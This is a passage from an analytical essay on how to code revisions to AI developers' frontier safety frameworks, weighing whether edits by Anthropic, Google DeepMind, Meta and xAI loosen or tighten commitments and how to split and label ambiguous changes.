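| Progress jumps to 18, and would be 8 without AI | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Progress jumps to 18, but higher spending alone would have brought 12 | Arguable | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Models could replace all research staff at similar cost, but a shortage of chips holds progress at 10, against 8 without AI | Probably not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

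In version 3.1, the first and last rows cover situations that the sentence in version 3.0 left out. The old sentence also covered a case that the new routes may miss, because it depended only on what a model *could* do. A model that could double the pace of progress without replacing every researcher would have crossed the old threshold even if Anthropic never used the model in its research. Under version 3.1, the second route requires that Anthropic observe or expect the doubling. The two texts are incomparable, meaning that neither covers every case the other does, and "mostly clarificatory" describes only part of the edit.

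The change from 3.3 to 3.4 is clearly a loosening. Any situation that meets the new second route also meets the old one, because doubling against two baselines includes doubling against one of them, and anything likely is also possible. The situations in the first two rows meet the old route but not the new one.

Anthropic disclosed the main effect in the changelog. People had asked whether it would consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools, and Anthropic answered, "We would not" (the first row of the table). It argued that the threshold should catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue if AI's contribution grew while other sources of progress dried up.

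This defence relies on what Anthropic meant, and the changelog entry for version 3.1 likewise refers to the company's "underlying intent". Intent is a good reason for a change but weaker evidence that nothing changed, because readers of version 3.1 had only its wording, which specified a comparison with a world without AI help. A coder should record that Anthropic disclosed its reason and one concrete consequence, but still code the row as loosened.

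It is uncertain how much the loosening mattered. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and thezvi gives July 15 as the cut-off date for the August 2026 Risk Report, so Anthropic judged its models under wording that was a week old. It concluded that capability growth was accelerating but had not reached twice its pace before AI assistance. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model in that report that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. We cannot say how close this came to the first route without knowing what score would amount to full replacement.

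To find out whether the new wording changed the result, a coder would need Anthropic to apply the version 3.1 text to the same evidence. If the press report is accurate, Anthropic's November prospectus treats the threshold as already reached, which suggests that any delay was short.

The blogger thought the new wording "harder to parse but fine". He expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a threshold as crossed when a model is obviously dangerous but doesn't meet the written definition. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because they won't adopt strict ones if they can never relax them. But he thinks they should need a much stronger case for relaxing a rule than they do now, especially when it is about to apply to them.

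Version 3.1 also contains an edit that clearly passes the test. Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, and said this was already true. Version 3.0 did not forbid a pause, the edit does not change the outcome in any case, and nobody could have relied on Anthropic being obliged to continue development.

### "We could always revise it"

Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 implies that it partly stated openly what had been true all along. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had said in the text that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. People had nevertheless come to see the policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, for which he held Anthropic responsible. He thought that pausing alone was never a core goal of such policies, and he did not believe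 that any leading company would make a significant lone pause because of them.

He did not call the revision a clarification, but others could use the argument to code the removal of the promise to pause as no change, so the argument needs an answer.

His argument treats two different powers as one. The first is the power to use an exception written into the policy, such as the old clause about reckless rivals. A coder must count such exceptions because they are part of what the old text allowed. The second is the power to replace the text, which a coder must leave out. A driver who breaks a speed limit today is still speeding, even though parliament could repeal the limit. If the power to amend counted as permission, every framework would already permit everything, and no revision could loosen one.

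Replacing the text also places a burden on the company. Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Someone who wanted to deploy a model against the old policy would have had to change it through the process that applied then, in view of staff and critics. A determined company may find these steps easy, but without them the policy would only describe the company's current plans and would not commit it to anything.

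On the third question, outsiders did rely on the stronger reading. One person who replied to Karnofsky recalled Anthropic employees saying that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but none saying that it would follow the policy only if every rival adopted one. Williams and Freund also read the old policy as committing Anthropic unilaterally to some of what it now only recommends to the whole industry.

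Anthropic's own description is even stronger evidence because it goes against the company's interest. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic writes that its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This slightly overstates the old commitment, which had the exception for reckless rivals, but it rules out the idea that the commitment had always depended on what other developers did.

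Karnofsky may still be right that the promise would not have held the first time it was really tested. A coder can record that possibility in a note on how much protection the public lost, but should then apply the same doubt to the commitments in version 3.0, since Anthropic can revise those too.

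## Splitting a change into parts

After establishing that an edit changes something, a coder must decide how many changes it contains. Krippendorff, whose textbook on content analysis Zhu follows, regards dividing a text into units as the decision that most affects the results and is hardest to detect in them. Even if a coder gets every direction right, the total can be misleading if they split some clauses into many changes and count others as one.

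### A rule for splitting

Coders should split a change when each part could be a separate commitment, with its own object (the thing it governs) and its own duty, and the developer could keep either part while breaking the other. They should keep the change whole when one part is a condition of the other or a concession made in exchange for it.

The change in Google DeepMind's rules on safety cases needs to be split. A safety case is a checkable argument that a developer has sufficiently reduced a model's severe risks. In Version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) promised that a model that had reached a misuse threshold would go on general release only after a governance body had found its safety case adequate. It also promised to keep updating the safety case afterwards. These commitments covered its AI research thresholds, which it then classed as misuse thresholds. Under Google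 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), models that reach the AI research thresholds also need the review before large-scale internal use, but after deployment the safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

DeepMind could review every safety case on time without updating any, or skip a review and still update diligently. The coder should therefore use two rows, with review coded as tightened and updating as loosened. In a single row, Zhu's rule for mixed changes would code the whole change as a weakening, and the totals would not count the wider review.

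Zhu made a similar ruling on xAI's revision of August 2025. xAI had weakened a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and another sentence described what the company "may also provide". Zhu treated that sentence as a separate disclosure commitment and gave it its own row. xAI could use outside testers without disclosing anything, or the reverse.

Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" should be coded as one change. A coder could split it into a new permission to deploy High models, which looks like a loosening, and a new duty to validate mitigations, which looks like a tightening. But the duty applies only when Meta uses the permission. If the old ban was absolute, the duty does not restrict anything Meta was free to do before, and splitting the change would record a tightening that does not exist. Zhu kept it as one row and flagged it as mixed.

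The rule exists because a coder can recombine independent parts. If one duty loosens and another tightens, and neither depends on the other, the two versions are incomparable overall. This method gives the wrong answer for Meta's clause. On the absolute reading of the ban, the parts would combine to give "incomparable", although the whole clause is plainly looser.

Thresholds need an extra rule because a threshold is also a condition. When a model reaches DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research, the company recommends a certain level of security, requires a reviewed safety case, and may aim to inform governments. If a coder attached the threshold to each of these, one edit to it would count three times. A threshold that several duties share should therefore have its own row, while a condition that applies to only one permission should stay with that permission. The coder then judges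 each duty as if the threshold had not moved.

### Sentences of mixed tone in central-bank research

Researchers who label central-bank statements also have to choose a unit. They call a statement hawkish if it points towards tighter monetary policy, dovish if towards easier policy, and neutral otherwise. *Op-Fed* (2025), a paper on annotating Federal Reserve transcripts, describes Trillion Dollar Words, a 2023 dataset by Shah and others in which each sentence has one of these labels. The sentences come from speeches, minutes and press conferences. *LabelFusion-TS* (2026) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with sentences from 1996 to 2022, of which trained annotators labelled 48% neutral, 27% dovish and 25% hawkish.

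Giving each sentence one label is simple, but it hides mixed content. *Op-Fed* gives an example of a dovish sentence about falls in employment and industrial production that "while still sizable, were smaller than those registered earlier in 2009". Large falls are a reason to ease policy, and shrinking ones are a reason to ease it less, but the label reflects only the first point. A coder who split the sentence might record one dovish part and one hawkish part, so it would no longer be counted the same way as a sentence that was dovish throughout.

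Cutting sentences at words such as "while" or "but" can work for coding tone because each half still has a tone. In a safety framework, the linking words often join a permission to its condition. Meta may proceed with a High model "only if" it has validated its mitigations, and a cut at those words would leave an unconditional permission and a duty no longer linked to it. A single sentence can also contain two independent duties, such as testing for biological risks and publishing the results, and giving each sentence only one label would merge them.

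The parallel fails in two other ways. Everything in a Federal Reserve statement bears on whether policy should be tighter or easier, so an analyst can reasonably let hawkish and dovish remarks offset each other. In a framework, a new duty to publish does not offset a lost limit on release. Coders of frameworks also compare two texts, so however they divide the old version, they have to divide the new one to match, even though the same content may appear there in a table or under another heading. They can still borrow the practice of setting the unit in advance and applying it to every text.

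### DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research

This threshold marks the point at which an AI model has sped up AI research enough to need stronger protection. Under Version 2.0, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Under Version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and the comparison is with "historical rates". In three edits, DeepMind dropped "can", deleted the 2x example, and replaced the dated baseline.

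Dropping "can" narrows the threshold. If the other words stay the same, the old threshold covers every model that the new one covers, because any model that has accelerated research was able to do so. It also covers models that could accelerate research but have not yet done so. If Google finished a model that could double the pace of AI progress and wanted to release it the following week, the model would have reached the threshold under Version 2.0 and needed an adequate safety case. It would not have reached the threshold under Version 3.0, and DeepMind considers the level of severe risk acceptable for a model that has reached no threshold.

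The edit matters less than this example suggests. Under version 3.0, DeepMind determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a threshold, which could cover the model in the example if the company expects people to use it for AI research. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual threshold. Its threshold for models that can fully automate a research team's work keeps the word "can".

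DeepMind also gives a reason to think that "can" and "has" rarely differ for long. It does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence of what a model can do. If Google starts using every strong model immediately, it will soon have that evidence. But faster research may take months to show, and thieves have as much reason to steal the model's weights on the first day as later. Under the new wording, the recommended security could arrive after it was most needed.

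The other two edits have no clear direction. "Substantially" might now mean less than a doubling, so that more models qualify, or more than a doubling, so that fewer do. "Historical rates" could include the slower years before 2020, which would lower the bar, or the years since 2024, which would raise it if progress has since sped up. The new baseline may also move as time passes, whereas the 2020–2024 baseline was fixed.

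The table uses invented figures. AI progress ran at 10 points a year in 2020–2024, has averaged 8 points a year since 2010, and has run at 14 points a year for the past two years. Each cell shows whether the model reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Pace needed | Use of the model has raised the pace to 18 | Use of the model has raised the pace to 24 | Model could raise the pace to 24, but nobody has used it |
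|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, double the 2020–2024 rate | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version 3.0, same bar as before | 20 | No | Yes | No |
| Version 3.0, double the average since 2010 | 16 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version 3.0, double the recent rate | 28 | No | No | No |
| Version 3.0, 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version 3.0, three times the 2020–2024 rate | 30 | No | No | No |

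The last column is the same for every reading of Version 3.0, so the change as a whole cannot be a tightening. If the new bar is as high as the old one or higher, the change is a loosening. If the new bar is lower, the two versions are incomparable, because only the new version covers the model that raised the pace to 18 and only the old version covers the unused model.

The codes look different when the coder splits the row:

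| | Kept whole (one row) | Split by edit (three rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted-conduct test | Loosened or incomparable, depending on the reading | "Can" dropped: loosened. Doubling deleted: reading-dependent. Baseline replaced: reading-dependent |
| Zhu's codebook | Weakened, with no mixed flag | Probably weakened three times |

Under the splitting rule, the row should stay whole, because the three edits define one threshold and DeepMind can't comply with one of them while breaking another. The coder should still examine each edit separately and record the results in a note to show which edit supports the label. Zhu explains the code by the lost number, and the note on the row does not mention "can". The "weakened" label is defensible, but the removal of "can" is a better reason for it than the lost number.

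The lost number is a weaker reason partly because DeepMind introduced it with "e.g.". Zhu's codebook treats items after "e.g." as illustrations, and changing an illustration is immaterial if the rule stays the same. Yet one of its worked examples counts this edit as a weakening. That example is consistent with the codebook's general rule if the doubling was the only clue to what "substantially" meant, since deleting it would then change DeepMind's rule. A coder who follows the general rule could reasonably disagree with the example.

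Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the exact Version 3.0 wording of this passage, so it does not restore "can", the doubling or the dated baseline. A coder should mark the row for this pair of versions as unchanged. The surrounding text did change. Version 3.1 drops the phrase "has met or will meet" and refers instead to thresholds that a model has reached, which makes it less clear whether an expected acceleration counts. This change belongs in a row about how DeepMind assesses models.

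In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Version 3.0 without listing any of the three edits. They wrote that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions but did not say that this threshold had changed.

### What splitting does to totals

Splitting a change adds rows, which can shift a percentage even though the framework is the same. Between Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, Zhu coded 17 changes as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment and 7 as strengthening one, so 71% of these changes went in the weaker direction. If a coder split the research threshold into three weakened rows, the share would rise to 19 of 26, or 73%. If the coder split all 17 this way and left the strengthened commitments whole, it would rise to 51 of 58, or 88%.

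Few coders would do this on purpose, but it can happen by accident. A coder who suspects a developer of backsliding may read the weakened clauses more closely and find more parts in them. Long clauses can also be split in more places than short ones, so a developer that writes in detail can appear to have changed more than one that writes vaguely. Even without splitting, detailed frameworks count for more in pooled figures. For example, Zhu traced 73 commitments from Anthropic's first policy and 17 from Naver's 2024 framework, which is public only as a summary.

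Zhu also tested how much the choice of unit affects the share of changes that readers could not identify from the developer's own account. Eight version pairs had an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Readers could not identify 64% of these from the accounts, including changes where the developer named the general area but not what had happened. When Zhu merged all the changes in each section of a framework into one unit, the 392 changes became 170 units, and the share fell to 49%.

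Part of this fall comes from the rule for merging. Zhu counted a section as identified if the account identified any change in it. If a changelog identifies one of the three changes in a section, two changes are unidentified when counting by commitment, but the whole section counts as identified. Zhu also tried a majority rule, which counts a section as unidentified if more than half of its changes are, and the unidentified share was then 58%. Moving from commitments to sections therefore lowered the share by 6 points under the majority rule and by 15 under the original rule.

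Zhu concludes that both units leave most change unaccounted for, but the unaccounted share for one of them is 49%, slightly less than half, with a confidence interval of 42% to 57%. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of unit affects results, but it doesn't show how much the choice affects the direction of change, because Zhu did not recompute the share of weakened commitments by section.

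With a fixed list of criteria, the number of items scored does not depend on the length of the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the scoring study that Zhu cites, applied the same weighted criteria to every developer. A long clause can earn a higher score on a criterion, but it cannot add criteria. Zhu rejected a rubric of this kind because it measures how good a framework is at one time and misses changes to commitments that no criterion covers. It would be more suitable for ranking developers than for finding out what a revision changed.

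### Keeping split rows together

Coders can keep the detail of split rows without inflating the totals by giving each row a parent identifier, a code for the clause it came from. Zhu's sheet already has an identifier for every commitment (DeepMind's research threshold is GDM-1-021), so a coder who splits a row only needs to add a letter. The safety-case clause might be split into SC-1a, the review before deployment, and SC-1b, the updates afterwards. A new commitment's parent is its clause in the newer version.

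If the parts are independent, the coder can work out the parent's direction from theirs:

| Directions of the parts | Direction of the parent |
|---|---|
| At least one loosened, the rest unchanged | Loosened |
| At least one tightened, the rest unchanged | Tightened |
| At least one loosened and at least one tightened | Incomparable |
| One loosened, one reading-dependent | Loosened on one reading, incomparable on the other |

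SC-1 would be incomparable. For DeepMind's research threshold, the last row gives the same result as testing the threshold whole, so a team that had already split it could recover the right result. When the parts are dependent, as with Meta's permission and its condition, the coder has to go back to the text and test the whole clause.

The coder can then report the totals twice, by part and by parent. If most changes are loosenings under both counts, the finding does not depend on how finely the coder split the changes. If the majority appears only when counting parts, a few long clauses may be producing it. The coder can also weight the parts of each clause equally so that they sum to one, with three parts counting as a third each. Long clauses then gain no extra weight, and the total still counts movement in both directions.

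Two coders can agree on every label and still disagree about how many rows there should be. Zhu's reliability checks do not cover this, because all three repeat runs started from the commitment list that the first pass had produced. The runs agreed closely on the outcomes (0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A team that plans to split changes should have a second person divide a few pages of a framework into commitments from scratch, and compare the two lists before anybody assigns a label.

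## Choosing a label for a change that stays ambiguous

Some changes still have no single direction after the coder has split off every part that can stand alone. Meta's rule for High models is one example, because its permission can't be separated from its condition and nobody outside Meta knows how strict the old ban was. Such changes are common. Zhu flagged 54 of the 306 changes traced from older texts as moving both ways, and that count excludes changes that are ambiguous for other reasons.

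Coders can handle a change that stays ambiguous in five ways. They can assign a default direction and add a flag, use a separate category for ambiguous changes, or record a direction for each reading or for each dimension of the commitment. They can also skip the label and score both versions against a fixed rubric.

### A default direction with a flag

In Zhu's codebook, a commitment that becomes stronger in some ways and weaker in others counts as weakened by default and gets the mixed flag (MIX). Weakening on a single dimension, such as a narrower scope or less disclosure, is enough for the weakened label.

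Coding every ambiguous change as a weakening is quick, gives every change a direction, and is hard for a developer to exploit. A company that replaces "will delay release" with "may delay release" can't get a better label by adding a promise to publish a summary in the same clause. Contract law similarly interprets an unclear clause against the party that drafted it.

A critic of the company can exploit the default more easily, because any loosening outweighs any amount of tightening. Suppose a developer doubles the frequency of its tests but extends its deadline for publishing the results from ten days to fourteen. Under the rule, the whole commitment counts as weakened. A coder who wants to find weakening only has to search long, mostly stricter clauses for one small concession.

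A team should choose its default label for ambiguous changes before it starts coding. Zhu added the rule for mixed changes after the first pass raised the question. Codebooks often develop this way, but by then Zhu had a full set of draft codes and, as the preprint acknowledges, a hypothesis. Counting every mixed change as weakened makes it easier to find that most changes weaken commitments. To guard against this, Zhu also reports the result without the mixed changes.

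The coding rule also covers only changes that both loosen and tighten a framework. Meta's rule for High models has the mixed flag in Zhu's sheet, although it only loosens on one reading of the old ban and only tightens on the other. A user who sees the flag would conclude that Meta had given something up and added something in return, which neither reading implies.

### What agreement between coders shows

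The best argument for a default is that coders apply it consistently. Zhu measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha for the outcome codes was 0.90 to 0.91 between the three re-runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each agreed with Zhu's codes at 0.92 on the fifty-row sample. On the 249 rows that at least one re-run had disputed, a fresh re-coding reached 0.78.

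These figures are high but leave some room for difference. On the fifty rows, the two other models put 78% and 77% of changes in the weaker direction, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes.

A rule that forces coders to pick a direction can also raise alpha without making any change clearer. In a hypothetical set of 100 changes, 40 plainly loosen a framework, 20 plainly tighten it and 40 do both. Without a rule, two coders each pick a direction for the mixed changes at random, so they agree on all 60 clear changes and about 20 of the mixed ones, and disagree on 20% overall. Since they call 60% of the changes loosened and 40% tightened, chance alone would produce disagreement on 48%, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.48, or about 0.58. If the codebook tells them to call every mixed change loosened, they agree on everything and alpha rises to 1. Alpha would also be 1 if the codebook told them to call every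 mixed change tightened, so it can't show which default is right.

Coders can agree on the outcome even when one has overlooked half the change. If one coder sees both the tightening and the loosening and another sees only the loosening, both record "weakened", but only the first adds the flag. A team would need to calculate alpha for the flag to find out whether coders recognise mixed changes reliably. Zhu reports alpha for materiality, outcome and announcement status, but not for the flag.

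The mixed flag seems less dependable than the outcome codes. In the final review of 92 disputed rows, Zhu changed five mixed flags and eight outcome codes, though every row has an outcome and few have a flag. Anthropic's compute trigger has no flag, although the new version binds in some cases where the old one did not. Removing the 54 flagged changes also lowers the number of changes in the weaker direction by only 53, from 230 to 177, so one flagged change seems to have an outcome that the rule does not allow. None of this affects Zhu's main findings much, but 54 is best read as an estimate.

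### A separate category

Databases of regulation in other fields often let coders decline to give a direction. The European Central Bank's MaPPED database, which covers banking rules in the European Union, has categories for tightening, loosening and ambiguous impact. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, sorts national investment measures into those that liberalise or promote investment, those that restrict or regulate it, and those that are "neutral/indeterminate". DEMIG POLICY, a database of migration policies, splits a reform into separate measures before coding how each one changes restrictiveness, which leaves fewer ambiguous cases.

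UNCTAD's label shows a risk of putting neutral and indeterminate changes in one category. A neutral measure does not affect investors, whereas an indeterminate one may affect them a great deal in a direction that nobody can establish. If coders of safety frameworks did the same, Anthropic's statement that it remains free to pause, which changed nothing, would get the same code as Meta's rule for High models, which may have ended a ban.

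Using a separate category for ambiguous changes is more honest than using a default label, because the coder doesn't have to record a direction that the text doesn't support. But from the label "ambiguous" alone, later users can't tell whether the coder found real movement in two directions, two possible readings or a missing fact, so they don't know what evidence would resolve the ambiguity.

The ambiguous category can also be misused in two ways. A coder who is reluctant to criticise a company can put every awkward row there and still appear careful. A company can also improve its record by wording a loosening vaguely, if clear loosenings count against it and vague ones are coded as ambiguous. A team can limit both problems by allowing the category only when the coder has described one concrete case in which the change loosens the framework and one in which it tightens it.

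A middle category may also reduce agreement. Zhu had this problem when coding whether developers had disclosed their changes, after the second version of the codebook added "partially announced" between "announced" and "silent". On the 33 sampled rows where that choice arose, the two other Claude models reached an alpha of only 0.59 and 0.60 with Zhu's codes, and nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. Merging those two categories raised raw agreement from 76% to 94%, but raised alpha only to 0.64 and 0.72. The line between "loosened" and "ambiguous" could be just as hard to draw.

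### One direction for each reading

Recording a direction for each reading keeps the most information. For Meta's rule, the row would list both directions, each with the reading of the old ban that implies it. If Meta later explained what it had meant, anyone could correct the row without reopening the documents.

The same method works for undetermined changes, but the coder uses possible values of the missing fact, such as how fast compute grows, instead of readings. The row for such a change needs a date, because the fact may change.

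The drawback is that the row no longer has a single label, and the number of entries can grow quickly. Two readings of the old text and two of the new one give four comparisons. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research needed five rows in an earlier table, one for the old text and four for possible meanings of the new one. Most of these readings lead to the same result, so the coder only needs to keep those that give different directions.

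Almost any changed sentence can be read, with some strain, as not loosening the framework. A coder who lists that reading next to the natural one makes a clear change look doubtful, and a coder who leaves out an inconvenient reading hides real ambiguity. Coders should therefore quote the words in the document that support each reading.

It also helps if the team fixes its rules of interpretation in advance. In Zhu's codebook, a list after "including" defines the scope of a commitment, while examples after "e.g." only illustrate it, so dropping an item from an "including" list is a material change. Zhu applied this rule to the disputed rows regardless of the result it gave. If a developer deletes cyber from "severe risks, including biological and cyber risks", the coder can't then propose a reading in which the shorter sentence still guarantees cyber tests.

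### One direction for each dimension

The coder could also keep one row but record a direction for each of Zhu's six dimensions, for example that scope tightened, obligation strength loosened and the other four stayed the same. Zhu's released sheet already notes which dimensions each change touched, so a team could add the directions without starting again. Zhu rejected coding obligation strength alone because changes of scope, actor and consequence account for most of the material changes in the corpus.

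This suits readers who care about one dimension. A journalist interested in secrecy could look at disclosure alone, and a lawyer could look at consequences.

Each dimension needs a rule for which direction counts as stricter, and the obvious rule sometimes fails. A broader scope makes a duty stricter but an exception looser. For example, OpenAI's clause about rivals would become looser if it covered more kinds of rival release. The coder has to ask whether the broader clause constrains the developer more or gives it more freedom.

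Coding by dimension also doesn't remove ambiguity within a single dimension. Meta's rule changes mainly in its consequence, and the direction of that change depends on how the rule is read. Anthropic's compute trigger is stricter in some situations and looser in others.

The most likely abuse is to label a change by counting how many dimensions tightened and how many loosened. Suppose a developer adds chemical risks to its tests, brings in an outside tester and publishes the results, but also replaces "will delay release" with "may delay release". The company could truthfully announce that the commitment is stronger on three of four measures, even though the one that loosened determines whether a dangerous model reaches the public.

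### Scoring both versions against a rubric

Coders can avoid judging the direction of a change by scoring each version against a rubric. Stelling and colleagues scored every framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, in steps of 10 or 15 points near the ends of the scale and 25 points in the middle. They gave lower scores to discretionary wording such as "we may consider". Two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could record which scores fell.

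| Revision | What changed | Criteria whose scores fell |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commitment to have outside red teams test safeguards disappeared | Outside verification of deployment measures; outside replication of tests; auditor involvement |
| xAI, same revision | "May" replaced "would" in several places, including on notifying law enforcement | Outside verification; escalation procedures; sharing information with outside bodies |
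| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | List of sources for monitoring after release disappeared | Monitoring whether mitigations work |
| Google DeepMind, same revision | Updates to safety cases became optional | Monitoring whether mitigations work |
| Google DeepMind, same revision | Capability thresholds became less precise | Threshold definition; risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, same revision | Risk relative to competitors may now justify deployment | Risk tolerance |
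| Google DeepMind, same revision | "Appropriate governance function" replaced three named councils | Advice and challenge |

The scores don't match the changes one to one. xAI's two changes lowered its scores on five criteria, and DeepMind's five changes lowered its scores on four. Two of DeepMind's changes affected the same criterion, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether one commitment had weakened or two.

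The table also leaves out everything that improved. In the same two revisions, Zhu coded ten of xAI's commitments and seven of DeepMind's as strengthened. Stelling and colleagues wanted to illustrate how commitments can weaken and did not claim to list every change, but a reader could mistake their tables for a summary of the revisions.

Unlike the labels, fixed criteria show where a developer stands after the change. This matters because loosening an excellent commitment to a good one differs from loosening it until nothing is left. Fixed criteria also allow comparison between companies. But a revision can loosen a commitment without changing its score, particularly in the middle of the scale, where the next step is 25 points away.

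This kind of rubric gives high scores to specific wording, whether or not the rule is strict. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 100% for evaluation frequency because it specified both a time interval and a rise in compute. They gave Naver's 2024 framework 90% for its quarterly interval and sixfold trigger, although the interval was only a goal and the sixfold increase had no unit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer could exploit this by adding precise figures that rarely constrain it.

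Rubric scores also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues write that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Several of them reviewed each score and revised the scores until few disagreements remained, and they published their reasons with quotations. Readers can therefore easily challenge individual scores, but they can't tell how often two people scoring separately would have agreed.

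They also warn against reading too much into a fall. A developer may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may have simplified the public text while strengthening what staff do. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish such adaptation from weakening. They add that the doubt matters most when a change is close to an important release. In one of their examples, xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

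The warning is sound, but it concerns why a developer changed its text. If a company finds that monthly tests catch everything that weekly tests do, moving to monthly tests loosens the commitment for a good reason. The coder can record the reason in a separate column. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0, which Stelling and colleagues cite as a better practice, would go there too.

### Five cases under five schemes

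The next table applies each scheme to changes described earlier. The labels under "default and flag" are Zhu's, except the one for the insider exclusion, which Zhu did not trace. In the rubric column, only the DeepMind entry and the old score for Anthropic's trigger come from Stelling and colleagues. The other entries in that column are estimates of how their criteria would apply.

| Change | Default and flag | Separate category | By reading | By dimension | Rubric |
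|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, High models | Weakened, MIX | Ambiguous | Loosened if the ban was absolute; tightened if it was temporary | Consequence: depends on the reading | Probably similar, since both texts have release criteria |
| Anthropic, compute trigger | Weakened | Ambiguous | Incomparable | Trigger: incomparable. Disclosure: tightened | Old text 100% for frequency; new text probably lower |
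| DeepMind, AI research threshold | Weakened | Ambiguous | Loosened if the bar stayed or rose; incomparable if it fell | Threshold: depends on the reading | Lower on two criteria |
| xAI, dishonesty rate | Weakened | Ambiguous | Incomparable, narrowly | Threshold: incomparable, narrowly | Probably lower |
| Anthropic, insider exclusion | Weakened | Loosened | Loosened | Scope: loosened | Unclear, since only the new text has a score |

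The default labels all five changes "weakened". It doesn't distinguish the insider exclusion, which is a clear loosening, from xAI's change, which is a loosening only if one ignores a case in which the new text is stricter. A separate category for ambiguous changes sets the insider exclusion apart as the clear case but treats the other four as equivalent. Recording the direction under each reading separates all the cases that differ in kind. It also shows that DeepMind's change is closer to a loosening than Meta's, because no reading of DeepMind's change makes it a tightening.

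The detailed record is more practical because anyone who knows the direction of a change under each reading can later apply a rule to produce the default label or the "ambiguous" label, but nobody can recover the readings from "weakened" alone. It is therefore best to put ambiguous changes in a separate category and record the kind of ambiguity and the direction under each reading. The team can then apply a default when it adds up its totals, where readers can see it and try another one.

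This takes longer than assigning a single label and is excessive when one reader is quickly checking one revision. A monitor that has to publish within hours could reasonably use Zhu's default and a flag, as long as it reports the flag wherever it reports the label.

### A draft codebook entry

The code *direction-ambiguous change* (AMB) applies to a material change to one commitment that still has no single direction on the permitted-conduct test after splitting. It does not apply when the direction is clear and only the size is unknown, or when the only doubt is whether outsiders can check compliance.

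Work through these questions in order:

1. Could the developer keep one part of the change while breaking another, with neither part a condition of the other? If so, give each part its own row and start again.
2. Do any words in either text have more than one reasonable reading? Write down each reading and quote the passage that supports it. If you can't establish what a text permits even roughly, code the row "unknown" and stop.
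3. Does the result depend on a fact that neither text gives? Name the fact and at least two plausible values.
4. For each reading or value, what could the developer do under the old text only, and what under the new text only? Give an example of each or explain why none exists, then record the result as tightened, loosened, incomparable or unchanged.
5. Are the results the same throughout? If they are all tightened, all loosened or all unchanged, use that label and not AMB. If they are all incomparable, code AMB-T (two-way). If they differ between readings, code AMB-R (reading-dependent), and if they differ with the missing fact, code AMB-U (undetermined). Use both codes if both apply.

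The note must contain the date of each file, the examples from question 4, the evidence that would settle the direction, the developer's own description of the change, and whether an outsider could show a breach before and after it. Here is the entry for Meta's rule on High models:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | Version 1.1, first file, February 2025: "Do not release" |
| New text | Version 2, April 2026: "Deploy with mitigations" |
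| Split off | Access to the model inside Meta (own row, loosened) |
| Reading A | The ban was absolute. Support: "we will not release the frontier AI externally" |
| Result on A | Loosened. Only the new text lets Meta deploy a High model with validated mitigations |
| Reading B | The ban lasted until mitigation. Support: "until risks can be mitigated" |
| Result on B | Tightened. Only the old text lets Meta release with mitigations it has not validated |
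| Missing fact | None |
| Code | AMB-R |
| What would settle it | Whether Meta assigned the High level before or after mitigation under version 1.1 |
| Developer's description | The change log gives both labels; the announcement mentions neither |
| Could an outsider show a breach? | Old: only if Meta published the model's risk level. New: only if it also published its validation evidence |

According to Zhu, the file that Meta uploaded in March 2025 under the same version number as the first file also changed this rule, so that it referred to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". A coder who started from the later file would be comparing a different trigger with the new one.

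Before using the entry on a new revision, two people should code the same rows separately and calculate alpha twice, once for the detailed codes and once for "ambiguous" against everything else. Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. If only the detailed codes fall below it, the team can still report how many changes are ambiguous but should not report how many are of each kind. The 54 rows that Zhu flagged would make a good practice set, along with some unflagged weakenings, since the coders also need to find ambiguous changes that nobody has marked.

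## How the label moves the overall count

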